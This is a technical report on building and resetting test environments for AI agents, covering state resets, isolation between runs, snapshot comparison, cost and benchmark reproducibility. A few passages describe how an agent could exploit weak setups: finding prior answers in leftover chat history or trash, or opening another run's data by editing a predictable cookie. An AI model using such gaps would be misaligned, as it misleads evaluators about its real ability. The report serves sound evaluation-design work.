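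With Poste.io, a setup script puts the 180 invoices in a real mailbox. It has to set their dates relative to the day of the run, because an invoice that is 20 days old today will be more than a month old in two weeks. The agent then searches by date and moves the old invoices to an archive folder. The mail server carries out the search and the moves as it would for any user. The main difference from Gmail is that Poste.io puts each message in a folder, while Gmail uses labels and allows several on one message. The evaluator can log in to the mailbox and check what each folder contains.

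Archiving works on a rebuilt website such as GoMail only if somebody has built that function. Garg and colleagues list reading, labelling and deleting among GoMail's main functions, but not archiving. Under WebHarbor's method, a coding agent would try the task, find no archive button, and add one that updates the database. Reviewers might ask for receipts and quotations that look like invoices. The developers could also keep the site's date constant, as REAL's developers did, so that the same 140 invoices are always the correct answer.

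Details outside the task description are easier to miss. In Gmail, the select-all checkbox selects only the messages on the current page, and the user has to click again to include the rest of the search results. If the rebuilt site shows all 140 invoices on one page, an agent that would have archived only the first page in Gmail will pass.

The same thing can happen with a simulated API. Suppose an agent calls one function to search for old invoices and another to archive them. By default, the real Gmail API returns at most 100 messages at a time, with a code for requesting the next page. If 140 invoices match, a simulation could use the same reply format but return all of them at once and leave the code field empty. An agent that never requests a second page would then archive every old invoice in the simulation but leave 40 of them in a real Gmail inbox.

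## Resetting state and keeping runs apart

If an agent archives 140 old invoices, testers have to move them back to the inbox before a second attempt. Gmail, Poste.io and a simulated API all need this kind of reset, but the work involved is very different. Testers who run several agents at once also need isolation, which prevents each run from reading or changing another's state.

### What counts as a correct reset

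A reset after a run is correct if neither the agent nor the evaluator can distinguish the new starting state from the original. The data may be stored elsewhere on the disk, but any series of actions must produce the same responses from both states, and every check in the evaluator must give the same result for both.

Record IDs can break this rule. If a script deletes a customer and recreates her with the same details, most applications will give the new record a new ID. An agent that looks customers up by name won't be affected, but the evaluator and any links may still point to the old record. Strictly speaking, the reset has failed because the ID is visible, but this does no harm if nothing in the task depends on the ID, or if the script gives the new ID to the evaluator and repairs the links.

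Timestamps cause subtler problems. In Toolathlon's homework task, only a student's latest submission counts. If a reset script resends the emails in a different order, an older file may become the latest one, and the correct grade could change from 10 to 0. A script can avoid this by importing each message with its original date, but many services set creation and editing dates themselves. A task such as "list the pages nobody has edited since March" would then have a different answer after every reset.

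Deleted items may also survive in a trash folder. According to Glama's catalogue entry *delete_page*, the delete command in a tool that connects agents to Notion archives a page, and users can restore it later. If a reset script uses this command to remove the previous agent's work, an agent that uses a browser could open the trash and find a finished answer, while an agent whose tools can't list archived pages wouldn't see it. Whether a reset works can therefore depend on the tools the next agent has.

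A delivered message is even harder to undo. The testers can delete it from the agent's "Sent" folder, but the recipient still has it. If the testers control the recipient's mailbox, they can reset that too. Otherwise the recipient may reply, and the reply could arrive during the next agent's attempt.

### Cleaning up a remote service

Testers can't replace Google's copy of Gmail with a fresh one, so they have to reverse the agent's changes through the interface that the company provides. A careful script would work as follows:

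1. Before the run, it saves a list of every item in the workspace, with its contents and settings.
2. After the evaluator has finished, it lists everything again and compares the two lists.
3. It deletes the items that the agent created.
4. It restores the old contents of the items that the agent edited.
5. It recreates the items that the agent deleted, starting with folders and other items that contain something else.
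6. It makes a third list and allows the next run to begin only if this list matches the first.

If the agent works through tool calls, the script could instead read the record of those calls and reverse them. That takes fewer requests but misses indirect changes. For example, when an agent uploads code to GitHub, GitHub may automatically test it, and the result stays in the project's history even though the agent made no call to create it.

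Testers can avoid much of the work of resetting state by keeping a master copy, giving each agent a duplicate, and deleting the duplicate afterwards. The reset script then doesn't need a record of what the agent changed, as long as the agent stayed inside its duplicate.

### How MCPMark handles Notion and GitHub

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 127 tasks through five MCP servers. Three give access to local software: a folder of files, a PostgreSQL database, and a web browser. The other two connect to Notion and GitHub through the companies' official interfaces. Wu and colleagues chose real services so that agents would face the conditions of actual use, such as automatic tests running on a live code project.

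Each task begins from a prepared state. The agent works, a script checks the result, and the benchmark then returns the environment to its original state. Notion accounts for 28 of the tasks and GitHub for 23. Wu and colleagues ran most models four times on each task, so a full test of one model needs 204 clean starting states on remote services.

The whole benchmark has only 38 starting states, so many tasks share one. The Notion tasks all start from nine public templates, including an online résumé, a travel planner for Japan and a guide to Toronto. Sharing them saves preparation, but a faulty reset can then affect several tasks. If one agent's edits to the résumé remain, the next résumé task will start from a page that its evaluator wasn't written for.

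The README for EvalSys' *MCPMark* code describes how testers set up Notion and GitHub. For Notion, they create a "source hub" and an "evaluation hub" and supply a separate access key for each. The source hub holds the originals, so testers can copy a template into the evaluation hub for each run and delete the copy afterwards. For GitHub, they supply the name of an organisation, a shared account that owns code projects, and can import a project from a saved export. Wu and colleagues call these environments "sandboxed", but on a remote service the sandbox is an area of an account, separated by the permissions that the company enforces.

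One GitHub task shows why replacing a whole project is better than undoing individual changes. The agent has to set up ESLint, a program that looks for mistakes in JavaScript code, to run automatically on every proposed change. The evaluator checks that the agent has created a branch (a separate line of work), added the right configuration files and opened a pull request (a proposal to merge the branch). It also checks that the automatic test failed once and then passed, since the agent is supposed to find and correct a mistake.

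If a clean-up script deletes the branch and closes the pull request, the closed request stays in the project's history and the next agent's request gets a higher number. Earlier test results may also remain. If the evaluator counts every result in the project, an agent that did everything right could fail because the project contains two failures and two passes instead of one of each. Importing the saved project under a new name avoids all of these leftovers.

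Faulty resets affect some scores more than others. Wu and colleagues report pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt, averaged over the four runs, and pass^4, the share it completes in all four. GPT-5 scored 52.56% on pass@1 and 33.86% on pass^4. If bad starting states caused 2% of runs to fail at random, an agent that would otherwise complete every task would score 98% on pass@1 but 0.98⁴, or about 92%, on pass^4. Faulty resets would therefore make the agent look less consistent than it is.

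### Where remote clean-up fails

Some actions can't be undone. The Notion server that Wu and colleagues chose offers 19 functions, including ones for creating and reading comments but none for deleting them. A clean-up script limited to these functions could remove a comment by deleting the page that holds it, but it couldn't restore the page as it was. The consequences can be worse outside an office workspace. A tester can ask a shop to cancel an order, but the shop may already have charged the card, reduced its stock and sent a confirmation.

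A clean-up can also stop halfway. Suppose a script has to delete 40 pages and recreate 10, and the connection fails after 30 deletions. If the script starts again from the beginning, it may try to delete pages that no longer exist and stop with an error. If it skips the remaining steps, the next agent begins in a workspace that matches neither the original state nor the one the last agent left. A reliable script checks the current state before each operation and makes only the changes still needed. The tester should also be able to mark a workspace as unusable until someone repairs it.

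Even importing the starting data into an empty workspace can fail. In *Request*, a report to the developers of another Notion benchmark, Yantha6 describes five failed attempts to import the benchmark's data from a ZIP file and asks for a public template that users could duplicate inside Notion instead. One user's report doesn't establish how often imports fail, but a benchmark that relied on the same import after every run would risk this failure hundreds of times.

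Automatic retries make leftover state harder to notice. EvalSys lets testers resume an interrupted experiment and repeats any task that stopped because of certain recognised errors. This is sensible, since an agent shouldn't fail a task because a connection dropped. But the agent may have created half of its pages by then, so testers need to reset the workspace before a retry as well as after a completed attempt.

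Remote services also limit how many calls a program can make. The clean-up script usually shares the agent's allowance, and listing a large workspace three times takes many calls. If the script exceeds a limit and doesn't wait, it may leave another reset half-finished. For GitHub, EvalSys recommends that testers supply access tokens from several accounts and spread the calls among them.

### Replacing a container

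Testers can reset a local application by replacing the changed copy with a fresh one, even if they don't know what changed. Zhou and colleagues package each WebArena site, including its database, as a separate image, so they can reset one site by replacing its container.

Replacing the container with a new one started from the same image handles most of the hard cases. The new container has the same record IDs, stored dates and trash folder contents, because they all come from the image. Replacing it also reverses changes nobody thought to look for, such as a setting the agent changed by accident. If an agent sends a message from one forum user to another, the message disappears for both, since the whole forum is in one container.

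Testers have to reset every application that the agent may have changed. For example, one kind of WebArena task asks the agent to create an account on one site that is identical to its account on another. An agent that confuses the two sites could change both, and resetting only the site it was told to change would leave the mistake on the other.

Starting a new container resets the application's data but not the system clock. The orders in WebArena's shop keep their original dates, so the correct answer to a question about "last month" would change as time passes. Developers can avoid this by writing exact dates into the instructions or by making the application use a fixed date.

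Since look-up tasks usually need no reset, testers can run them first and leave the resets for later. They can compare the database before and after this batch to check whether an agent changed something by accident.

### When the data sit outside the container

The container method works for WebArena because all its data is inside the images. Many applications store their data in a volume, which is storage separate from the container that remains after the container is deleted. This is useful for ordinary users, since a company that installs a new version of its mail server doesn't want to lose its mail.

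*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) gives agents customer records in EspoCRM, a file store, the chat program Rocket.Chat and a project tracker. Milsom keeps the EspoCRM data in volumes so that client records, attachments and IDs stay the same from run to run. To return EspoCRM to a known state, he refills the volumes with the starting data.

Restarting such an application is therefore not a reset. The effect of each operation depends on where the data are:

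| What the testers do | Changes to data inside the container | Changes to data in a volume |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the container and start it again | Remain | Remain |
| Delete the container and start another from the image | Disappear | Remain if the new container uses the same volume |
| Delete the container, restore the volume from a saved copy, and start another container | Disappear | Disappear |

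The top row can mislead testers even when an application has no volumes. Stopping and restarting a container keeps the agent's changes, because it is still the same container.

Milsom also switched off the script that normally resets Rocket.Chat, to keep the message history for later inspection. This could affect some tasks. In one, the agent works out whether a person's savings would cover at least six months of expenses, then posts a pass or fail message in Rocket.Chat. Every task comes in two versions, one with a brief instruction and one that specifies the files and formats. If the chat history remains after an agent completes one version, an agent working on the other might find the answer there.

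Old messages could mislead the evaluator in the same way. Milsom uses a language model to judge the chat transcript in tasks like this. If the transcript includes a correct message from an earlier run, the judge might credit an agent that posted nothing. Testers can prevent this by showing the judge only the messages from the current run, but that wouldn't stop the agent from reading the old ones. Saving the chat history to a file and then resetting Rocket.Chat would solve both problems and leave a full record for inspection.

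Whichever method testers use, they have to wait until the application is ready before starting the agent. A container can be running while the program inside it is still loading its database, and an agent that starts too early may find a shop with no products or receive an error. Milsom's setup script waits until the chat program, the file store and the project tracker all report that they are working.

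### Giving each session its own data

Developers who write their own application can make resets much simpler by keeping separate data for each session. The websites in *OSWorld 2.0* do this with cookies, storing the data for each cookie value as JSON. Testers can reset a site for one agent by reloading the original JSON under the same cookie value, or they can give the next agent a new value and ignore the old data. Either way, the application keeps running and the other agents can continue their work.

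CUA-Gym, a collection of environments for agents that operate computers, provides three calls for managing an application's state: *set* loads a particular state, *reset* restores the starting state, and *diff* lists what has changed. A benchmark can then use the same calls for every application, however each one stores its data.

These methods suit small, purpose-built applications. In GitLab and Canvas, many users share one database because they need to see one another's work. Splitting that database by session would mean rewriting much of the program. Even with per-session data, agents on a shared server can still affect one another, for example when one agent's request crashes the program for all of them.

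The separation can also fail at the browser. If an agent clears its cookies during a task, the site can no longer match the agent to its data. If the cookie values are predictable, such as "run1" and "run2", an agent could open another agent's mailbox by editing its own cookie. Long random values make this much less likely.

### Agents that disturb one another

In WebArena, Zhou and colleagues also use stored cookies, but to log each agent in automatically as a particular user, such as a shop customer with more than 35 orders. If ten agents use the same copy of the shop, they are all logged in as that customer and share one shopping basket and one order history.

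Agents that share a site can spoil one another's tasks. Suppose one agent has to find out when the user last bought shampoo while another is buying some. If the purchase goes through before the first agent checks the order history, that agent will report the new date, and the evaluator will reject it because the stored answer is the original date. One task on WebArena's store-management site is to find the customer who has cancelled the most orders. The stored answer is Samantha Jones, but another agent could make that wrong by cancelling a few orders for someone else.

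Two attempts at the same task can also interfere with each other. If two agents each have to create a forum account with the same username, the second to register will find the name taken, simply because it started later or took longer.

A simple rule determines which tasks can safely share a copy. Let R be the set of data that a task reads and W the set that it changes. Tasks A and B can run together if:

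W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ R_A = ∅

In words, neither task may change anything that the other reads or changes. Two look-up tasks always satisfy the rule because they change nothing, so their W sets are empty. A task that orders shampoo and a task that asks about the last shampoo order break it, because the first changes what the second reads. The rule also applies to tasks that run one after another without a reset, but in that case only the earlier task can affect the later one.

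R and W should also include whatever the evaluator reads. Even then, testers know only what a task is supposed to read and change. An agent may search the wrong part of the site, open an unrelated order or delete something by mistake. Testers can use the rule to plan which tasks to run together, but it doesn't guarantee that the runs are independent.

Giving each agent its own container is safer because an agent can then do anything to its copy of the shop without affecting the others. However, this takes more memory and computing power. Testers who can't run a copy for each agent can run the look-up tasks together on one copy and the state-changing tasks one at a time, resetting the copy after each.

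On remote services, separate folders or pages may not be enough to keep runs apart. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent editing an online résumé in Notion first searches for a page titled "Online Resume". If two agents use the same access key at the same time, the search could return both of their copies, and one agent might edit the other's page, leaving both with the wrong result. Testers could give each agent a key that reaches only its own copy, or run the tasks one at a time.

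Separating runs from one another doesn't by itself seal them off from the internet, which requires separate restrictions on the network.

### Comparing everything before and after

An evaluator that checks only for the desired result can miss damage elsewhere. In one WebArena task, the agent has to ask on the forum whether it needs a car in New York. Zhou and colleagues check that the post is in the right community and contains the words "a car in NYC". An agent that posted the question and also deleted ten of the user's old posts would pass.

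Agent-Diff, a framework for testing agents that work through APIs, takes snapshots of the database before and after a run and compares them. The comparison shows every record the agent added, removed or edited, and the evaluator can require these changes to match the expected ones.

We can treat a snapshot as a set of entries, each consisting of a table, a record ID, a field and a value. If B is the snapshot before the run and A the one after it, the new entries are A \ B (everything in A that isn't in B) and the lost entries are B \ A. An edit to a field produces one of each, because a new value replaces the old one. The agent passes if the new and lost entries are exactly those the task calls for.

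A full comparison is stricter than counting records. In the *HANDBOOK.md* task about exit interviews, the calendar begins with 283 events and should end with 286. An agent could book the three interviews correctly, add a fourth by mistake and delete somebody's dentist appointment. The total would still be 283 + 4 − 1 = 286, so the count would be right, and a check for the three interviews would also pass. A full comparison would reveal the extra interview and the missing appointment.

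Some changes during a run come from the application rather than the agent. Applications record login times, count page views and run maintenance jobs in the background, and an evaluator that counted these changes as errors would fail every run. Testers therefore need a list of fields to ignore. They can make one by starting the application, logging in, waiting as long as a typical run takes, and comparing snapshots from before and after. Any differences are background activity. The list should be as short as possible, because the evaluator can't detect unwanted changes in the fields it ignores. If it ignored all dates, for example, it would miss that an agent had moved a meeting.

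The same comparison can test a reset. The testers take a snapshot of the original state, let an agent change as much as possible, reset the application and take another snapshot. Any difference outside the ignored fields means the reset is incomplete. Finding no such difference is good evidence that the reset works, but the comparison covers only the database, and the agent may also be able to see things stored elsewhere, such as uploaded files or a search index.

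All of this requires full read access to the application's data, which testers don't have on a remote service. The agent may have changed a sharing permission or notification setting that the service's interface doesn't expose.

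## What runs, copies and upkeep cost

Resets and separate copies add little to the cost of a single attempt, but these costs add up because a benchmark may need hundreds of attempts and training an agent can take tens of thousands.

### How long a full run takes

Testers can estimate the time from start to finish with a short formula:

running time = attempts × (reset time + task time) ÷ parallel workers

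Zhou and colleagues say that resetting a WebArena site takes between a few seconds and one minute. At one minute each, 812 resets in a row would take about 13.5 hours. Resets in *WebHarbor* took 6.68 seconds on average, so 812 in a row would take about 1.5 hours.

For the task time, Zhou and colleagues had five computer science students attempt 170 of the tasks, which took them 110 seconds on average. An agent may be faster or slower, but the figure is good enough for an estimate:

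| Time per reset | Resets alone | Full run, one worker | Full run, five workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 13.5 hours | 38.3 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 6.68 seconds | 1.5 hours | 26.3 hours | 5.3 hours |

Making resets nine times faster shortens the whole run by only 31%, because the agent still needs the same time for the tasks.

WebArena needs a reset only after tasks that change its state. If these made up 35.6% of its tasks, as in WebHarbor, a full run would need 289 resets, or 4.8 hours at one minute each. Many testers reset far less often. According to *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), the official advice for WebArena is to reset once after each run of the whole benchmark. This takes almost no time, but changes made in one task can affect later ones.

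WebHarbor's developers also timed two other operations:

| Operation | Mean | Median | 90% finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an environment | 7.43 s | 6.75 s | 9.37 s |
| Resetting it | 6.68 s | 6.00 s | 9.00 s |
| Running the evaluator | 4.04 s | 4.00 s | 7.00 s |

All these times include data transfer and container management, so restoring a site's data alone takes less than 6.68 seconds. WebHarbor's sites are also much smaller programs than WebArena's, where a reset may have to restart all of GitLab. The formula should also include the evaluator's time, which at 4.04 seconds per attempt would add about 55 minutes to 812 consecutive attempts.

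### Why doubling the workers doesn't halve the time

The formula assumes that a reset takes the same time regardless of the number of workers. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Docker, the program that most of these benchmarks use to run containers. On a server with 192 processor cores, preparing a WebArena environment took 44.6 seconds with 4 workers, 68.9 seconds with 8, and 120.8 seconds with 16.

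With 110-second tasks, 4 workers would finish 812 attempts in 8.7 hours. If the time fell in proportion to the number of workers, 16 workers would need 2.2 hours, but slower preparation raises this to about 3.3 hours.

Competition for the same hardware can also distort measurements of an agent's speed. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) scored agents on five sets of WebArena sites at once, but timed them one task at a time on a single set. The timing machine had eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. It had no graphics processor because the language models ran on their providers' computers. One set of sites therefore doesn't need expensive hardware.

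Testers can avoid waiting for resets by keeping spare copies ready. *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) creates 128 virtual desktops before training begins, then resets each one after a task and returns it to the pool. If every worker has one spare copy, the agent can start its next task on the spare while the used copy resets. The running time then depends only on the longer of the task and the reset. With 110-second tasks and one-minute resets, a single worker would finish WebArena in 24.8 hours, slightly faster than with WebHarbor's 6.68-second resets and no spare. However, each worker needs memory for two copies.

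### How much disk space the copies need

The software company ServiceNow maintains WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of the WebArena benchmark, and has twice reduced the size of WebArena's images. An early edition of ServiceNow's *Environments* listed four images totaling 76 GB, down from 399 GB. The current edition lists a total of 56 GB. The newer images came out in February 2026, according to ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*.

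| Site | Original image | First reduction | Current image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store management | 19.9 GB | 4.98 GB | 2.9 GB |
| Shop | 117 GB | 17.8 GB | 13.3 GB |
| Forum | 107 GB | 19 GB | 8.41 GB |
| Code hosting | 155 GB | 34 GB | 31.6 GB |
| Total | 399 GB | 76 GB | 56 GB |

The encyclopedia needs another 100 GB of downloaded data, and the map needs another 60 GB. By comparison, the pictures for all 153 WebHarbor sites take about 17 GB.

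A smaller image can make resets slower. ServiceNow's first reduced images stored some data compressed and unpacked it when a container first started. Unpacking took about 30 seconds for store management and two to three minutes for the forum. Testers who reset the forum by starting a new container would wait that long every time.

Size also limits what researchers can do with existing benchmarks. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on several versions of the same website. WebArena's encyclopedia takes up 89 GB, so six versions packaged the same way would have needed about half a terabyte. Partly for this reason, *TimeWarp* uses newly built, lighter sites.

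Ten containers don't need ten times the space of one, because an image consists of read-only layers that all its containers share. Docker stores these layers once and gives each container a private layer for the files it changes. Different images can share layers too. Epoch AI, a research group, used this to shrink the 2,290 images for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real Python projects. The full set became ten times smaller, at 67 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

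Docker normally copies a whole file into a container's private layer the first time the container changes any part of it. This wastes disk space for WebArena's shop, whose database consists of a few huge files. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *WEBSERV* that each container running the shop used 6.78 GiB of its own. Ten containers would need about 73 GB on top of the 117 GB image. The total of 190 GB is far below the 1,170 GB that ten full copies would take, but most of the extra 73 GB is data that no agent has changed.

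Lu and colleagues avoided this with block-level copy-on-write. The storage system divides files into small blocks that all containers share, and a container gets its own copy of a block only when it changes that block. Each shop container needed 28 MiB instead of 6.78 GiB and started in 1.78 seconds instead of 8.96. For 200 containers, the private data would shrink from about 1.3 TiB to 5.5 GiB.

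Copy-on-write also helps with virtual machines. Qin and colleagues' virtual desktops each need a disk of about 24 GB, but copy-on-write cut the physical space used by 88% and made preparing the disks 37 times faster.

### Why memory is harder to share

Copy-on-write storage did not reduce memory use in Lu and colleagues' test, because each container still ran its own web server and database. A shop container used 1.74 GiB, slightly more than the 1.63 GiB it used under Docker. At that rate, 200 containers would need about 350 GiB.

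Yan and colleagues reduced memory use by letting several agents share the running programs and a starting database, while storing each agent's changes separately. When an agent clicks a button, the system identifies the agent and directs the web server to that agent's data. To reset one agent's environment, the system waits for that agent's unfinished requests to complete, prepares a clean set of data, and switches the agent to it without restarting the programs.

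This gives large applications such as GitLab something like the per-session data in *OSWorld 2.0*, while keeping their original interfaces. With eight workers on WebArena, memory per environment fell from 2,103 to 464 MiB, private storage from 6,757 to 13 MiB, and preparation time from 68.9 to 25.7 seconds. Most of the memory saving came from sharing the programs. In a separate test with eight environments, copy-on-write alone reduced the applications' memory use from 15,560 to 13,882 MiB, and sharing the programs as well reduced it to 3,261 MiB.

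Resets became 5.5 times faster for GitLab but only 1.03 times faster for the shop. Copy-on-write cut the time to copy the shop's 3.6 GB database from 5.5 seconds to 0.07 seconds, but the system still had to prepare the rest of the environment and check that the site was working.

When agents share programs, data that the developers overlook could pass between them. Yan and colleagues compared four models on three benchmarks to check whether sharing affected scores. All 12 scores were higher with sharing than with Docker. Most differences were small, but one model rose from 24.4% to 34.4% on OSWorld. If the two systems were equivalent, some scores should have been lower with sharing. Docker may have failed more often under load, which would have reduced its scores because the researchers counted unresolved software errors as failed tasks. Whatever the cause, the results don't show that the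 cheaper system leaves scores unchanged.

Other recent systems copy an agent's whole working environment, including programs that are already running. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a way to save the environment while the agent waits for its language model to reply, so saving adds no delay. Returning to a saved point takes milliseconds if the copy is still in memory. *BunshinRL* (2026) applies the same idea to attempts that begin with identical actions. If eight agents start by opening the same file, the system can open it once, then give each agent its own copy of the environment when their actions diverge.

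### Labour on each side

Renting computers for local copies is fairly cheap. Qin and colleagues calculated that hosting a virtual desktop cost between $0.23 and $2.10 a day, depending on the machine. The machine with the highest cost per desktop had 96 processor cores but only 192 GB of memory, enough for 36 desktops. Another with the same number of cores but 768 GB of memory could run 128 desktops at $0.78 each. Desktops rarely use the processor at the same moment, so many can share it, and memory is much cheaper to add than processor cores.

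People's time usually costs more. Most of the work on a rebuilt website comes before the first run. WebHarbor's 57 contributors, for example, spent five months on its sites. Benchmark developers don't have to build a remote service, but its accounts, resets and tasks need regular attention.

Local copies need upkeep too. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* reports frequent timeouts when many agents used the WebArena sites at once, even with a setup copied from Lu and colleagues. The team spent much of its time restarting failed environments. Training on WebArena cost about twice as much as training on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, and the team left out some planned comparisons as a result.

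### When a local copy pays for itself

Suppose a laboratory wants 100 state-changing tasks on five websites. It could use the real services or rebuild them. The following figures are assumptions:

- Rebuilding takes 20 hours per site, or 100 hours in total. After that, somebody spends ten minutes on repairs for every 500 attempts.
- Setting up accounts and reset scripts for the real services takes 30 hours. After that, somebody spends ten minutes on problems for every 50 attempts.

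The laboratory breaks even when the hours saved on problems equal the extra hours spent on building:

break-even attempts = (local set-up − remote set-up) ÷ (remote labour per attempt − local labour per attempt)

Each attempt here takes 0.2 minutes of labour on the real services and 0.02 minutes on the local copies, a saving of 0.18 minutes. At that rate, the local copies make up the 70-hour (4,200-minute) difference in set-up time after about 23,300 attempts.

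| Use | Attempts | Labour with real services | Labour with local copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one model four times on each task | 400 | 31 hours | 100 hours |
| One training run | 20,000 | 97 hours | 107 hours |
| Three training runs | 60,000 | 230 hours | 120 hours |

The training figure comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and a training program makes its successful behaviour more likely. Lu and colleagues collected 200 attempts per training step and reported results after 99 steps, or about 20,000 attempts. Yan and colleagues used 12,800 attempts.

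The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the real services caused a problem every 20 attempts instead of every 50, it would fall to 8,750. If each site took 40 hours to rebuild, it would rise to about 56,700. Some repairs depend on how much time passes, not on the number of attempts. If 22 of the 100 tasks went out of date within three years, roughly as happened with WebVoyager, and each took an hour to fix, the real services would need another 22 hours of work.

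For a small test that nobody plans to repeat, using the real services takes much less labour under all these assumptions. This advantage shrinks as more laboratories use the same tasks, because each must set up its own accounts on the real services, while the local copies need building only once. Suppose every laboratory makes 400 attempts and needs two hours to install the local copies. Three laboratories would spend a total of 94 hours on the real services or 106 on local copies, and four would spend 125 or 109. If suitable local copies already exist, even a single small test takes less labour on them.

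In reinforcement learning, waiting time can matter more than labour. Lu and colleagues ran up to 512 attempts at once on four rented servers, and each training step took about 12 minutes. They used 64 graphics processors to run and train the model. A laboratory with ten accounts on a remote service could run only ten attempts at once. If each attempt took 170 seconds including the reset, collecting 200 attempts for one step would take 57 minutes. Over 99 steps, the extra 45 minutes per step would add about 4,700 processor-hours, mostly spent waiting.

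## Whether a benchmark gives the same result twice

A benchmark can be reproducible in three ways:

- Same initial state: every attempt at a task begins with identical data, and the software responds to the same actions in the same way.
- Same score: two laboratories that test the same agent get scores that differ by no more than chance would explain.
- Same ranking: if one agent beats another in one laboratory, it also does so in the next.

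Identical starting conditions, similar scores and a stable ranking are separate kinds of repeatability, and none guarantees the others. Two attempts can begin in identical containers and end differently because the model chose different actions. A ranking can stay the same when every score changes, for example when a new CAPTCHA blocks five tasks that all the agents used to complete. If two agents are only half a point apart, a small change in their scores can reverse their order.

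How far chance can move a score depends on the tasks. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and an agent completes task i with probability pᵢ. If its attempts are independent, the standard deviation of its score from one run to the next is:

σ = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ÷ N

Tasks that the agent always or never completes add nothing to the variance of its score, and a task that it completes half the time adds the most. An agent that always completes the same 40 of 100 tasks scores 40% in every run. An agent with a 40% chance of completing each task also averages 40%, but its standard deviation is 4.9 points, so about one run in 20 would score outside the range from 30% to 50%. A score outside that range probably has another cause, such as a redesigned website.

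### What went wrong with OSWorld in 15 months

Drift is change in a remote service over time that alters a task or its correct answer. Some of OSWorld's desktop tasks send the agent to live websites. The developers spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release in April 2024. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), users still reported about 300 faults over the next 15 months, and some ten people spent two months repairing them. The causes included:

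- Redesigned pages: speedtest.net removed the option to export results as a CSV file, which one task needed.
- CAPTCHAs: the car-rental site Budget.com began to show them partway through the period.
- Regional blocks: NBA.com restricted visitors by location.
- Expired dates: booking tasks stopped working as time passed, so the developers extended the booking periods from four months to eight or more.
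- Download limits: OSWorld's starting files and reference answers were on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads whenever too many people fetched them. The developers moved the files to Hugging Face.

The download limits could stop tasks that otherwise ran entirely on the tester's machine. Another eight tasks need a Google account.

Many of the 300 faults had nothing to do with drift, including ambiguous instructions, evaluators that rejected good work, and programs that hadn't finished loading. XLANG Lab doesn't count the faults by cause, so the total doesn't show how fast websites change. If the ten people worked full time, they spent about 3,200 hours, or 11 hours per fault. At that rate, repairing 22 outdated tasks would take about 240 hours, but the average includes harder problems, and replacing an expired date is much quicker.

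Outside testers who found a broken OSWorld task had little reason to report it, and some changed the task in their own copies, occasionally in ways that raised their scores. Two laboratories could then publish "OSWorld" scores for different sets of tasks. XLANG Lab now runs each agent itself for its verified leaderboard.

### Blocked tasks and outdated tasks

Outdated tasks, which made up 22% of WebVoyager, lower every agent's score but may leave the ranking intact, because nobody can complete a task that depends on a deleted page. Four agents did rank in the same order on WebVoyager's live sites and on WebHarbor's copies of them. But blocking depends on the tester's location, network address and browser, so two laboratories can lose different tasks on the same day. Blocked tasks made up about 38% of Online-Mind2Web in the experiments for *WebHarbor*.

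If websites block 38% of an agent's tasks and the testers count these as failures, an agent that completes 70% of the tasks it can reach scores 43%. In a laboratory where websites block only 10% of the tasks, the same agent scores 63%.

Testers can instead leave blocked tasks out of the score, as WebHarbor did. Blocks then no longer lower the score, but it covers fewer tasks and a different mix of them. When WebHarbor compared three agents on Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, only 139 were valid for all three. If the same 38% had been blocked each time, 186 would have remained, which suggests that the agents lost partly different tasks. Scoring all three agents on the same 139 tasks made the comparison fair to them, but 128 of those tasks only required finding information, so it covered very few state-changing tasks.

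*Web$hell* (2026) did something similar with WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about live websites. It dropped every question whose source page had disappeared or no longer contained the answer, which left 420. Anyone comparing another agent with the one in the paper needs the same 420 questions, and some of their source pages may have changed since.

### One benchmark, many sets of rules

Laboratories have also disagreed about what to do when a live task breaks. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people check each of WebVoyager's 643 tasks and compared 11 published results. The table gives six of those results.

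| Agent | Tasks | Who judged success | Effect of a CAPTCHA | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's own agent | 643 | People and a model | Not reported | 57% |
| Wilbur | 643 | A model, from one screenshot | Counts as a failure | 53% |
| Agent-E | 643 | People | Counts as a failure | 73.2% |
| Browser Use | 588 | A model, with people rechecking failures | Not reported | 89% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | A model | Not reported | 85.8% |
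| OpenAI's Operator | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 87% |

Browser Use's developers left out 55 tasks as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues found that many were merely difficult. Counting all 55 as failures would have lowered the agent's score from 89% to 81.4%. The developers also had people correct only the runs that the model had marked as failed or uncertain. Runs wrongly marked as successes were therefore never corrected, and the corrections could only raise the score. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe rated 4.5 stars where the original required five.

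Where an agent is run from also affects its results. ESPN may leave the NHL off its home page in some countries, and European visitors often have to dismiss a cookie notice first. Agent-E's developers ran it from India, but most other developers didn't say where they ran their agents.

Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark to remove these differences. Their version has 535 tasks, 35 for each of 14 websites and 45 that start from a search engine. Each website task names the site the agent must use, since under the original rules an agent that failed on one site could try another. More than 75 of the original tasks contained fixed dates. In the new version, a script sets dates relative to the day of the test, so that a hotel search, for example, always begins 20 days ahead. This also keeps the difficulty steady, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach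 a later date. They also changed a task about locksmiths "open now" to one about locksmiths open at 10 a.m.

The new rules let a person solve a CAPTCHA on a site required for the task. Testers may repeat an attempt that failed because of an outside problem, such as an outage, but not one that failed because of the agent's reasoning or a bug in its software. Two researchers judge every attempt against written criteria.

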